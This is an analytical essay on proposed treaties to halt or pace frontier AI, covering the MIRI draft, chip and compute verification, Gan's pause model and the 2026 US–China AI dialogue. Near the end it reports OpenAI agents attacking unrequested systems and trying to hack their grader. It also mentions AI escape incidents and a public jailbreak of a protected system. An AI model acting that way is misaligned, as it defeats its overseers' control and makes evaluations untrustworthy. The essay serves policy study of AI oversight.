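Better algorithms would steadily weaken these limits, though nobody is sure how quickly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. Suppose a model takes 10²⁴ operations to train when the agreement begins. At threefold a year, an equally capable model would take 10²² operations after about four years, which 16 unmonitored chips could perform in a week. At sixtyfold, the same drop would take less than 14 months.

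The draft therefore restricts four kinds of research:

- methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train;
- ways to spread training across many small sites;
- better methods of manufacturing AI chips;
- faster or more efficient designs for AI chips.

Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, would remain legal if it did not advance general abilities, but it would be hard to tell which research qualified. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, came out of work on machine translation in 2017, so a reviewer might well have approved it as an application. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed for a given result about sevenfold. The restrictions on chips would also affect smartphone chips, because some of the same processes make both those and AI chips.

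A division of the technical body, with a representative from each member country, would decide which restricted work governments may allow under supervision and which they must prohibit. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change these categories immediately, so a scientist's project could become illegal overnight. The change would last thirty days, after which the Executive Council would have to approve it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines only how governments could enforce a ban and leaves open exactly which research it should cover.

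Members could not fund, teach, publish or host prohibited research, and would have to punish people who did it. Scher thinks the penalties could plausibly include prison. A footnote in the draft suggests that governments might treat a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity, as Gromyko proposed in 1946 for breaches of his ban on atomic weapons. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted research, and the technical body could track where they work. The draft estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences.

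In the United States, a ban on publishing research might violate the First Amendment. The main precedent cited for such a ban is the 1946 law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it, even outside government. In 1979 the government sued a magazine, *The Progressive*, to stop it from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before a higher court could rule. Scher admits that nobody knows whether the law is constitutional. It also covered a field that was already mostly secret, whereas tens of thousands of people already know how to do AI research.

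Scher considers requiring researchers in sensitive areas to submit their results to inspectors before publishing. He warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate work. That risk seems hard to avoid when the rules are vague and can change quickly.

It is also unclear how well the ban would work. Scher cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind two leading models needed less computing power than eight H100s provide, an amount the draft would leave unmonitored. But many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, and the larger tests would be easier to detect. He guesses that a ban would cut frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, even the 10 percent figure would extend the four years in the example above to about 42, and the 14 months to about 11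 years. Progress might not slow that much, because those most likely to continue would be well-funded scientists in secret government projects.

A bigger problem is that the authors designed these measures for human researchers. They wrote in 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence, so members could keep running them. A year later, Scher expected AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement took effect. Governments would then have to control what models do as well as how companies train them. Barnett considers this much harder, because a model that takes tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a few.

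### Punishing violators

A member that suspected a secret project could request a short-notice inspection, and the host country would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. The draft treaty takes this idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention but weakens it by requiring the Executive Council to approve each inspection by consensus. The United States or China could therefore block an inspection on its own territory, or a finding that it had broken the agreement. Baruch tried to abolish this kind of veto in 1946. The veto would not affect the routine monitoring of registered chips.

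The draft relies on force as a last resort. Any member with credible evidence that a country or company was building superintelligence, or was about to, could take "Protective Actions" against it, including cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Members could do this even to countries that never joined. Except in emergencies, members would have to try measures such as sanctions first. An attacker would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and could not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

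One objection is that this could start a war. The authors reply that governments would attack anyway if they thought their survival was at stake, and that clear rules would deter violations and discourage misuse. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the whole agreement as a way to avoid such attacks by giving frightened governments other options. Abecassis, one of the draft's authors, compares the agreement to the defensive alliances that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat.

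These arguments are more convincing for small countries than for large ones. A promise not to retaliate probably wouldn't survive an American strike on a Chinese data centre, or a Chinese strike on an American one. Countries outside the agreement would not have made the promise. The 2025 attacks on Iran's nuclear sites are also cited as a precedent, but they stopped the inspections that showed where Iran's uranium was.

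The same difficulty affects withdrawal. The rule that a departing country must give up its chips would prevent an exit like North Korea's from the NPT, but nobody could easily make the United States or China comply. The paper mentions stronger options, such as switches that would let the two countries permanently disable each other's chips.

### How the agreement could end

The draft has no expiry date. Its authors suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend). They also mention strong controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to develop AI. Since amendments need consensus, either the United States or China could keep the ban in place indefinitely.

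*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compares seven ways to relax or end a limit on training compute. It rates each on accuracy (whether it would show that the danger had passed), verifiability (whether everyone could tell that the condition had been met), how much freedom it leaves governments, and its record in earlier treaties.

| Approach | Accuracy | Verifiability | National freedom | Precedent |
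|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition for ending | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety research and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
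| Parties set the conditions later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

(His text rates the precedent for having no condition as low, although his table has it as medium.)

Finke considers accuracy the most important, which favours waiting for progress in safety. But he gives an example of how hard such progress is to measure. In about 3,000 hours of testing, nobody got one protected AI system to produce harmful output in all ten test cases. When a similar test was opened to the public, several people succeeded within five days. Counting incidents would be simpler, but someone who wanted to keep the ban could cause incidents deliberately.

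He recommends a five-year agreement. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, subject to governments' approval. If the governments could not agree, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. This reverses the MIRI draft's default, because either great power could end the restrictions after five years by refusing to agree. AI companies could also spend those years preparing to race as soon as the limits expired.

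Five years may also be too long for the parties. In Gan's illustrative model, a pause stops being worth its monitoring costs at month 18.9, or at month 25.5 with matching safety research that both countries verify.

Finke would let a country leave with four months' notice, a third of what the MIRI draft requires. He chose this period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and he wants members to be able to respond if an outsider starts to catch up. If no outsider could catch up, he would prefer no withdrawal clause, citing the relative success of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty. This is a strange example, because that treaty allowed any party to end it with two years' notice, as Japan did.

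### A Baruch Plan for AI

Another proposal would put AI under a much stronger international body. *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI* (Guerreschi, 2025) calls for a global federal organisation to manage the dangers of AI and share its benefits fairly. Guerreschi's group, launched in December 2024, takes its name from the American plan of 1946. He hopes the organisation would bring "ever-more advanced, safe AI", whereas MIRI's priority is to stop development until it is safe.

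He also wants many countries to write the treaty together. He doubts that other states would obey strict rules drawn up by the United States and China, so he proposes an assembly modelled on the convention that wrote the American constitution in 1787. Powerful states would have more votes and a larger share of the benefits.

This is a reasonable criticism of the MIRI draft, under which most countries would accept rules that two others can change. But the American states of 1787 had recently won a war together and already shared a weak central government. The United States and China are rivals, as the United States and the Soviet Union were in 1946, and the original Baruch Plan failed because neither government wanted to make the political concessions it required. Guerreschi's proposal offers both presidents safety and a place in history, which may not be enough to make them share control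 of their most valuable technology. Finke likewise rates a global project low on both national freedom and precedent. A global project seems more plausible after a halt has lasted for some time, and the MIRI draft lists it among the possible conditions for lifting the ban.

### Power, lost benefits and timing

Critics worry that a government able to track chips, monitor researchers and approve training runs could become authoritarian. Scher and colleagues accept that it could misuse these powers, but think the current path is worse, because whoever controls a superintelligence might gain unrivalled power. They say that between one and ten people might be in that position. This weakens their argument by assuming that a superintelligence would obey its owners, since they think nobody is on track to build one that would. Their point that less advanced AI can also help governments watch and control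 people is stronger.

The authors also admit that a halt would give up useful technology, hurt investors and end the United States' lead. They answer that existing models and specialised tools would remain available, and that no other industry would accept a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. The second argument's strength depends on the 10 percent figure. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 percent of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more, assuming that AI comes to outperform people at every task, so most gave a lower figure.

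Someone can also accept that superintelligence is dangerous but doubt that a treaty is the right response. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) points out that the case for decommissioning AI development also requires showing that a treaty is the best way to avert catastrophe and that governments must adopt it now. It finds that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues for these two claims far less fully than for the danger itself.

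MIRI gives three reasons for acting early: nobody knows how close the dangerous models are, chips will spread to more places, and governments could probably never prove that they had deleted a finished model. These are good reasons to prepare now, but weaker reasons to begin the halt itself now. Barnett, who helped write the draft, recommends policies that would keep a halt possible at relatively small cost today. MIRI also expects governments to start with smaller steps, such as tracking their own chips and telling each other about major training runs in advance.

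## How rival states could monitor AI development

Limits like those in the MIRI draft would be of little use unless the United States and China could each tell whether the other was keeping them. In an early and fairly hopeful study, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) reviewed half a century of nuclear inspections and concluded that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of checking an AI treaty would be ones that nuclear inspectors had already managed. Baker was at Stanford University and did most of the work under contract to OpenAI.

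### Baker's argument from nuclear inspections

Baker considers only the training of AI models on thousands of specialised chips, because algorithms and data are harder to track. He assumes that the chips would have built-in features for checking them, such as an activity log that shows any tampering. He then asks whether the main objections that states raised to nuclear inspections would be any more serious for AI.

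Governments might not want to reveal where their data centres are or let foreigners near them. But nearly every country has told the IAEA where its nuclear plants are, and the superpowers told each other where their missile bases were. Under New START, inspectors counted the warheads on an opened missile while a soft cover hid their design. Baker thinks AI inspections could be just as discreet if engineers found ways to check a chip without exposing the data on it.

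He estimates very roughly that inspecting chips in data centres would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards, or less. To overcome legal and political resistance, he suggests starting with a limited system and expanding it later. IAEA safeguards covered only research reactors at first, and the superpowers inspected each other's medium-range missiles before their long-range ones.

The best nuclear verification systems have a good record. Baker finds no known major failure of safeguards backed by the Additional Protocol, of inspections under the INF and START treaties, or of the network that detects nuclear tests. He acknowledges that few states have seriously tried to cheat these systems. Earlier, weaker safeguards missed secret plants in Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria.

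That history weakens the case for starting small. The IAEA could learn from its failure in Iraq because Iraq had not finished a bomb when inspectors uncovered the programme. If an early, incomplete monitoring system missed a secret superintelligence, there might be no chance to improve it.

### How chips compare with uranium

Advanced chips are in some ways easier to control than uranium. Many countries have uranium deposits, but Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips. Chips are also easier to count than nuclear material, because they are separate objects that an inspector can number and check. At a large reprocessing plant, measurement error alone can leave several bombs' worth of plutonium unaccounted for.

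Nuclear material emits radiation and leaves traces. Such traces exposed North Korea's false declaration in 1992. Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI, and an ordinary chip keeps no record of its past computations.

A chip can train one model after another, whereas a bomb uses up its plutonium. Inspectors who count chips also cannot tell whether anyone has copied a finished model, so they would need to detect a forbidden model during training.

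### Following the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Lisa Thiergart, describes in more detail how inspectors might do this. It was published in 2025, but the text dates from November 2024. The judgements of readiness in this table mostly follow that paper.

| Check | What it can reveal | Does it work now? | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
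| Records from chip factories and sellers | How many chips exist and who has them | Partly; chips already sold are harder to trace | Output and customers |
| Chips that report their location | Whether a chip has left its declared site | Not reliably | Roughly where each chip is |
| Satellite images and signs of heavy power use | Large data centres | Yes, for the largest | Little that rivals cannot already see |
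| Inspectors and cameras on site | Missing or undeclared chips at that site | Yes, if the host lets them in | The size and layout of the site |
| Evidence of what the chips computed | Forbidden training runs | Mostly not | Possibly code, data and model weights |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and false declarations | Yes | Anything the person knows |

The first step would be to record every new chip as it leaves the factory. Scher and Thiergart think this is practical because few companies make advanced chips and export controls have kept most of the chips in a few countries. But China is building its own chip industry, so it would have to admit inspectors to its factories too. Baker notes that in the nuclear negotiations, the main uranium producers opposed safeguards on mining. The leading chipmaking countries may likewise object to factory inspections.

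Governments would also have to declare the chips they already had. Inspectors could check the declared sites, but a chip left out of the first declaration might go undetected for years.

Chips could help by reporting where they are. A chip would answer signals from servers around the world. Because nothing travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within a thousandth of a second of the signal being sent must come from less than 150 kilometres away. The chip would identify itself with a secret key, so the method works only if nobody can extract the key. Current chips probably need better protection against tampering before rival states could rely on this.

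The largest data centres are hard to hide from satellites. An advanced AI chip, with its share of the cooling and other equipment, draws more than a kilowatt, so a site with 100,000 chips needs well over 100 megawatts. A site with a thousand chips needs about a hundredth of that and looks much like other commercial buildings. Developers are also getting better at spreading one training run over several sites. Scher and Thiergart therefore think tracking chips is more reliable than searching for secret data centres. They also think inspectors may have to watch fairly small sites.

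Inspectors could start visiting declared sites almost immediately, because they would need little more than permission, a list of chips and some security cameras. They could confirm that the chips were there and stayed there. These visits would be less intrusive than most of those that Saddam Hussein obstructed, but they would not reveal what the chips were doing.

### Showing what the chips computed

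A data centre could keep a register of every job its chips performed. Inspectors would confirm as much of the register as possible, then work out whether the unexplained computing time was enough for a forbidden training run.

Suppose a centre has 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips and the limit is 10²⁴ operations, as in the MIRI draft. A run of that size takes about 280,000 chip-hours (hours of work by one chip). The centre has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so inspectors would have to account for more than 96 percent of its work to rule out a violation. Over a year, that share would be 99.7 percent.

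They could do this by rerunning a random sample of the listed jobs and comparing the results. A single forbidden run would be about 0.3 percent of this centre's work for the year. If the jobs were all the same size and rerunning one always exposed a false entry, a sample of about 940 would have a 95 percent chance of catching the forbidden run. That would be a small fraction of the centre's work, but the jobs would contain companies' code and data, so inspectors would have to rerun them in a data centre that both governments trusted not to leak, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

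Limiting the connections between chips might avoid this problem. When many chips train a model together, they must exchange updates to billions of weights, whereas a chip that is only running a model sends out text, which is very little data. Inspectors could therefore let a group of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside. The group could still serve customers but would be of little use in a large training run.

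Inspectors could enforce limits on AI development by checking what goes in and out of the computers, without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart think this would take only minor changes to existing technology. *If you can't trust then verify* uses the American inspectors outside the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk as a model for checking computers. This method is the closest to theirs, because they checked what went in and out of the factory without seeing the work inside.

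A more ambitious idea is to attach a secure processor to each chip. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared job, and control which other chips the chip could communicate with. An enclosure would destroy the chip if it detected tampering. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. The two governments would also have to agree on who built the device, since each would worry that the other had hidden something in it to steal data or shut the chips down.

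Governments might also want to test each other's finished models, perhaps to confirm that they were below some level of ability. Some Nvidia chips already have a protected mode that could run only software both sides had approved, without revealing either side's secrets to the other. Lawfare describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the British government's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic could all inspect the same code before it ran on their private data. The demonstration is encouraging, but its participants wanted to cooperate, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a major government.

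It is also unclear what such tests could prove, because a model may have abilities that the testers fail to find. Examining the model's internal workings might help, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* says these methods are not yet mature enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) also considers some verification workable, but expects detailed rules on AI in mobile devices such as weapons to face severe political obstacles. A treaty limited to large data centres would avoid that problem, though it would leave most military uses of AI unrestricted.

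### Asking people

Interviews and whistleblowers could reveal what cameras would miss. Scher and Thiergart expect them to be effective and useful for checking many kinds of claim. In the past, informants exposed both the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme and Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz.

Informants may come forward late. The Soviet scientist Vladimir Pasechnik did so 17 years after the ban on biological weapons opened for signature. Scientists who inform have to be willing to risk their careers, or much more, and a government can reduce its risk of exposure by telling as few people as possible. Formal interviews would worry governments too, because an inspector allowed to question a rival's best engineers can also try to recruit them.

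Informants may become rarer as AI takes over more of the research, since a secret project would need fewer people. Scher and Thiergart suggest designing AI systems to refuse to help violate international agreements. They thought a few years of research would probably make this feasible for 2024 systems, but it might be extremely difficult for more capable ones. A government would also have to believe that its rival had built its AI this way.

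### What counting compute misses

A limit on training compute does little to stop developers from improving algorithms or running small experiments, which is why the MIRI draft also restricts research. A compute limit also doesn't cover the work that AI systems now do to speed up research, which may be the biggest gap.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives some idea of how large this effect already is. METR, which evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It found that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

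It was also confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, so an inspector who tracked only the compute used for Anthropic's training runs would probably have missed the change.

The size of the acceleration is uncertain. METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how it analyses the tests, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. It is also unclear how far the result applies to complicated real-world work.

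*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that AI accounts for less than half of the company's acceleration. When AI makes researchers more productive, their company has a strong reason to give them more compute to test their ideas, and Tadepalli credits some of the acceleration to that extra compute. Tadepalli uses a model in which the pace of software progress is proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is research labour, human or AI, and C is the compute available for research.

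If Tadepalli is right, treaties should limit the compute used for research as well as for large training runs. In Tadepalli's model, cutting research compute to a tenth would slow software progress by almost two thirds. But a 6.6-fold increase in research labour would cancel out the cut, and AI could supply extra labour much faster than universities can. AI systems that do research also run on chips, so a limit on a country's total compute would restrain both research compute and AI labour, but it would restrict ordinary users much more than a narrower limit would.

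This also weakens the case for limiting the connections between chips. That method lets a data centre run existing models freely, which is safe only if those models cannot do much to develop better ones. Otherwise, inspectors would have to monitor how people use every copy of a capable model. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights in a few very secure data centres and monitoring them closely, but this would not work for models whose weights are already public.

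METR's visit also resembled a small-scale inspection. Anthropic let METR see a great deal, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers move faster. If an American company is this careful about what an invited evaluator publishes, a government would be even more careful with a rival's inspectors. But METR could freely publish its main conclusions. Its role resembles that of the third-party inspector that Coe and Vaynman suggested for arms control, which would work only if both governments trusted the inspector.

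Even inspectors with full access may disagree about whether a developer has crossed a limit. Anthropic has a threshold meant to give early warning of the risks from automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its models as of mid-July were low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. American and Chinese officials would find it harder to agree on such a question, so a treaty would be easier to enforce if it limited things that inspectors could count.

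### Why a pause gets harder to monitor

In Gan's model of a pause, a follower that secretly cheats at the start needs 12 months to close a six-month gap, because 81 percent of its initial progress comes from copying the leader's ideas and it has less to copy as the gap closes. It must then rely on its own slower research. In a simplified version of the model, catching up takes ln(1 + u)/δ months, where δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month and u is the initial speed of copying divided by that of the follower's own research. With δ = 0.13 and u = 3.9, catching up takes about 12 months.

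Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, doubling their compute every six months. Gan assumes that quadrupling compute only doubles the pace of research, so their research capacity doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating two years into the pause can therefore do its own research four times as fast as it could have at the start with a model of the same ability, and it catches up in 5.74 months. Its publicly known models are still as far behind as before, so the leader may not realise how much warning time it has lost.

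Gan then assigns a value of 1 to a country's survival and 4 to full control of the technology. Each country expects half the control if both pause or both develop AI. Gan sets the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if only one develops AI and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

- If both pause, each gets 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5.
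- If both race, each gets 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0.
- A country that advances while its rival waits gets 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2.
- The country that waits gets 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6.

A country that discovers cheating therefore does better to resume the race than to keep waiting, which makes its threat to do so believable.

Monitoring finds a secret project at an average rate of m per month, so the chance of finding it within the w months the follower needs to catch up is 1 − e^(−mw). Given the payoffs, cheating stops being worthwhile once mw reaches 0.383, the natural logarithm of 2.2/1.5. Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27m, and each will accept a reduction of at most 1.5, the difference between the payoffs from pausing together and racing. Both conditions can hold only if the follower needs at least 6.89 months to catch up.

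The cost to each country of enough monitoring rises from 0.86 at the start of the pause to 1.46 by month 18 and 1.80 by month 24, which is more than the gain from the agreement. The limit comes at month 18.9, but it depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Change to the basic example | Last month in which the agreement is worth its cost |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
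| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worth it |
| A country needs two months to restart its programme | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing | Never worth it |

Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause itself safer. Gan assumes that when both countries pause, it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 10 percent to 6.8 percent. The figure of 31.8 months comes from halving the cost of monitoring, without adding matched safety research. The calculation stops at that point because the pause is due to end at month 36, and a follower that began cheating later could not catch up before then.

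These dates are not forecasts. Gan used illustrative inputs and left out false alarms and the danger of revealing secrets to inspectors. Gan also assumed that a leader overtaken during the pause would lose decisively. But in Gan's own simulation, a leader that waited out the full 36 months while the follower cheated would still be first to build AI better than top human experts in every field.

Whether the agreement works also depends heavily on the assumed risks. When Gan uses the much higher risks from that simulation, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, resuming the race would be so dangerous that nobody would believe a threat to do so.

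The general point depends less on these numbers. If growing compute shortens the time to respond, stopping both countries from adding chips could make a treaty more workable, since the catch-up time in the model would then stay the same. Such a limit would make inspections of chip factories even more important, and it would be expensive because companies also want those chips for ordinary products.

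### Advice from nuclear verification

Panda and McKeon advise against worst-case thinking but recognise why governments find it hard to avoid. The more damage a technology could do, the harder it is for a government to dismiss an unlikely scenario. American planners never entirely stopped fearing a Soviet first strike. Governments would probably fear a secret superintelligence just as persistently, and the data centre arithmetic shows that inspectors would have to account for almost everything to rule one out.

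They also call definitions "really annoying (and critical)". In the hydrogen bomb debate, for example, nobody settled how much fusion a bomb could use before it counted as a Super. An AI treaty would have to define which chips count, how to measure an operation, and whether further training of an old model is a new run. If negotiators left these questions vague, they would probably argue about them after the first suspicious inspection.

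Their other main advice is to do the technical work now, even if an agreement looks unlikely, and to assemble the experts negotiators would need. They want AI and nuclear specialists to talk to each other more, and propose an exchange of experts on verification. Harack likewise thinks early research could make future agreements easier by reducing their cost and governments' security fears. The AI industry has shown some interest. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, written by advocates of verification, reports that in July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI.

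Developing verification methods in advance would affect what governments could do if they wanted an agreement, though it would not make them want one. If the United States and China agreed to a limit on AI tomorrow, their inspectors could soon count chips, but most methods for checking what those chips compute would still need years of research.

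## The American–Chinese talks and the proposals to slow AI, 2026

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on the risks of AI. That autumn the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American AI companies, called for slower progress or agreed limits. Neither government has publicly proposed a treaty banning any kind of AI development. The diplomacy is roughly at the stage Bohr hoped for in 1944, with rivals talking before either has finished the technology or anyone has written terms.

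### What the presidents agreed in September

Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September. The White House published the American account of the results as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and Xinhua published the Chinese government's as *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The table combines these accounts with American officials' statements about the talks, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has led for the United States. The last three Chinese entries are suggestions rather than official positions. They come from *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article on the November dialogue by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television.

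| Subject | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents to report | Those that threaten national security | Models that escape or go out of control, with rules on what to report and how fast |
| What to discuss next | How to test advanced models before release | What counts as a major risk |
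| Other countries | No "drift toward global governance" | More countries should have a voice |

The White House said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese list of results uses "AI" throughout. Trump's officials use "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the dialogue's name does not mean that the two governments are discussing a ban on systems far beyond human ability.

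The new channel for reporting incidents is the most concrete result. It could stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate cyberattack. But it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). By mid-November neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

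Reporting an incident could also expose secrets. To explain how an AI agent escaped, a government might have to reveal the software flaw the agent used, which the other side could then exploit. Yuyuan Tantian argues that the rules should also cover how to respond when a government fails to report. Such rules would make the channel more than a way to exchange messages, but they could work only for incidents that the other side discovered in some other way.

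The two governments did not agree to any limits on training, chips or research, or to any inspections. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) lists competition over technology among the questions they left unresolved. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating. The two countries' armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

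### Did the November exchange take place?

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said that the meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to share their methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Xi and Trump discussed AI. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for more coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Trump said afterwards that they both thought at least minimal guardrails were a good thing. When a reporter asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to *Trump* (2026) in the Danish newspaper B.T., which cites a Reuters report.

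It is much less clear whether officials held the separate exchange they had promised for November. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention one. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article that Caixin published on 24 November, still described the next round as planned for that month. Officials may have met privately, but by early December there was no clear public sign that they had.

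Bessent announced one new agreement. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations on its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xi's published remarks are more general and do not mention the armed forces. The pledge would be very hard to verify, because the same software can usually run with or without a person approving its decisions.

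Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent sees no contradiction between competing and cooperating on safety. Chinese officials may find it harder to separate the two, because any serious limit on AI would have to address chips.

### The gap in computing power

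In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), the research group Epoch AI compared one of China's largest data centres, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch estimates that Horinger has about 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient than Nvidia's.

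Two sites are only a rough guide to two countries, but imagining that each country had only its one site shows why it would be hard to find a limit that both governments considered fair.

- **A limit on the size of a training run.** If the limit were the most that Horinger could do in 90 days, Colossus 2 could reach it in just over six. If the agreement then collapsed, the United States could immediately start a run about 14 times larger than China could manage in the same time.
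- **A freeze on the number of chips.** This would make the American advantage permanent for as long as the treaty lasted.
- **Equal computing power.** The United States would have to shut down 93 percent of its capacity.

China and the United States have obvious reasons to refuse the freeze and equality, respectively. The limit on training runs seems the most negotiable, because the leading country would give up more at first but could quickly resume. The 1946 dispute over stages involved a similar imbalance, since the United States could have rebuilt its bombs.

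American officials also expect their advantage to last. Bessent said that the Chinese were "probably many years behind" in making chips, and that keeping the lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A government that believes this has little reason to make concessions soon. Groves's forecast that the Soviets might need twenty years to build a bomb had the same effect in 1945.

China can reduce American leverage without matching the most advanced chips, though Bessent may be right about those. He said that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips they can buy with a licence, because they were trying to build their own supply. In December the Chinese AI company DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial traffic for one of its models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei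 Ascend chips* (2026). Running a finished model is easier than training a new one, so this is only partial evidence that China is catching up.

If China doubled its capacity every six months and the United States doubled its own every year, China would take almost four years to close a fourteenfold gap. Delaying negotiations would then favour the United States if the decisive advances came within those four years and its companies could control the results. If the advances came later, the United States would have done better to negotiate while it still had a lead to bargain with. Waiting has another drawback in Gan's model, because a follower with more compute can catch up faster, which leaves inspectors less time to notice.

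### Amodei's plan to slow down

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants to use the American lead to gain time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gives two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He was also alarmed when a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet.

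He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about alignment from the weak models of the time. He thinks they could learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. His plan has three steps, which could overlap:

1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
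2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) added an outline for legislation, including speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still called a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", and he praised the new incident channel.

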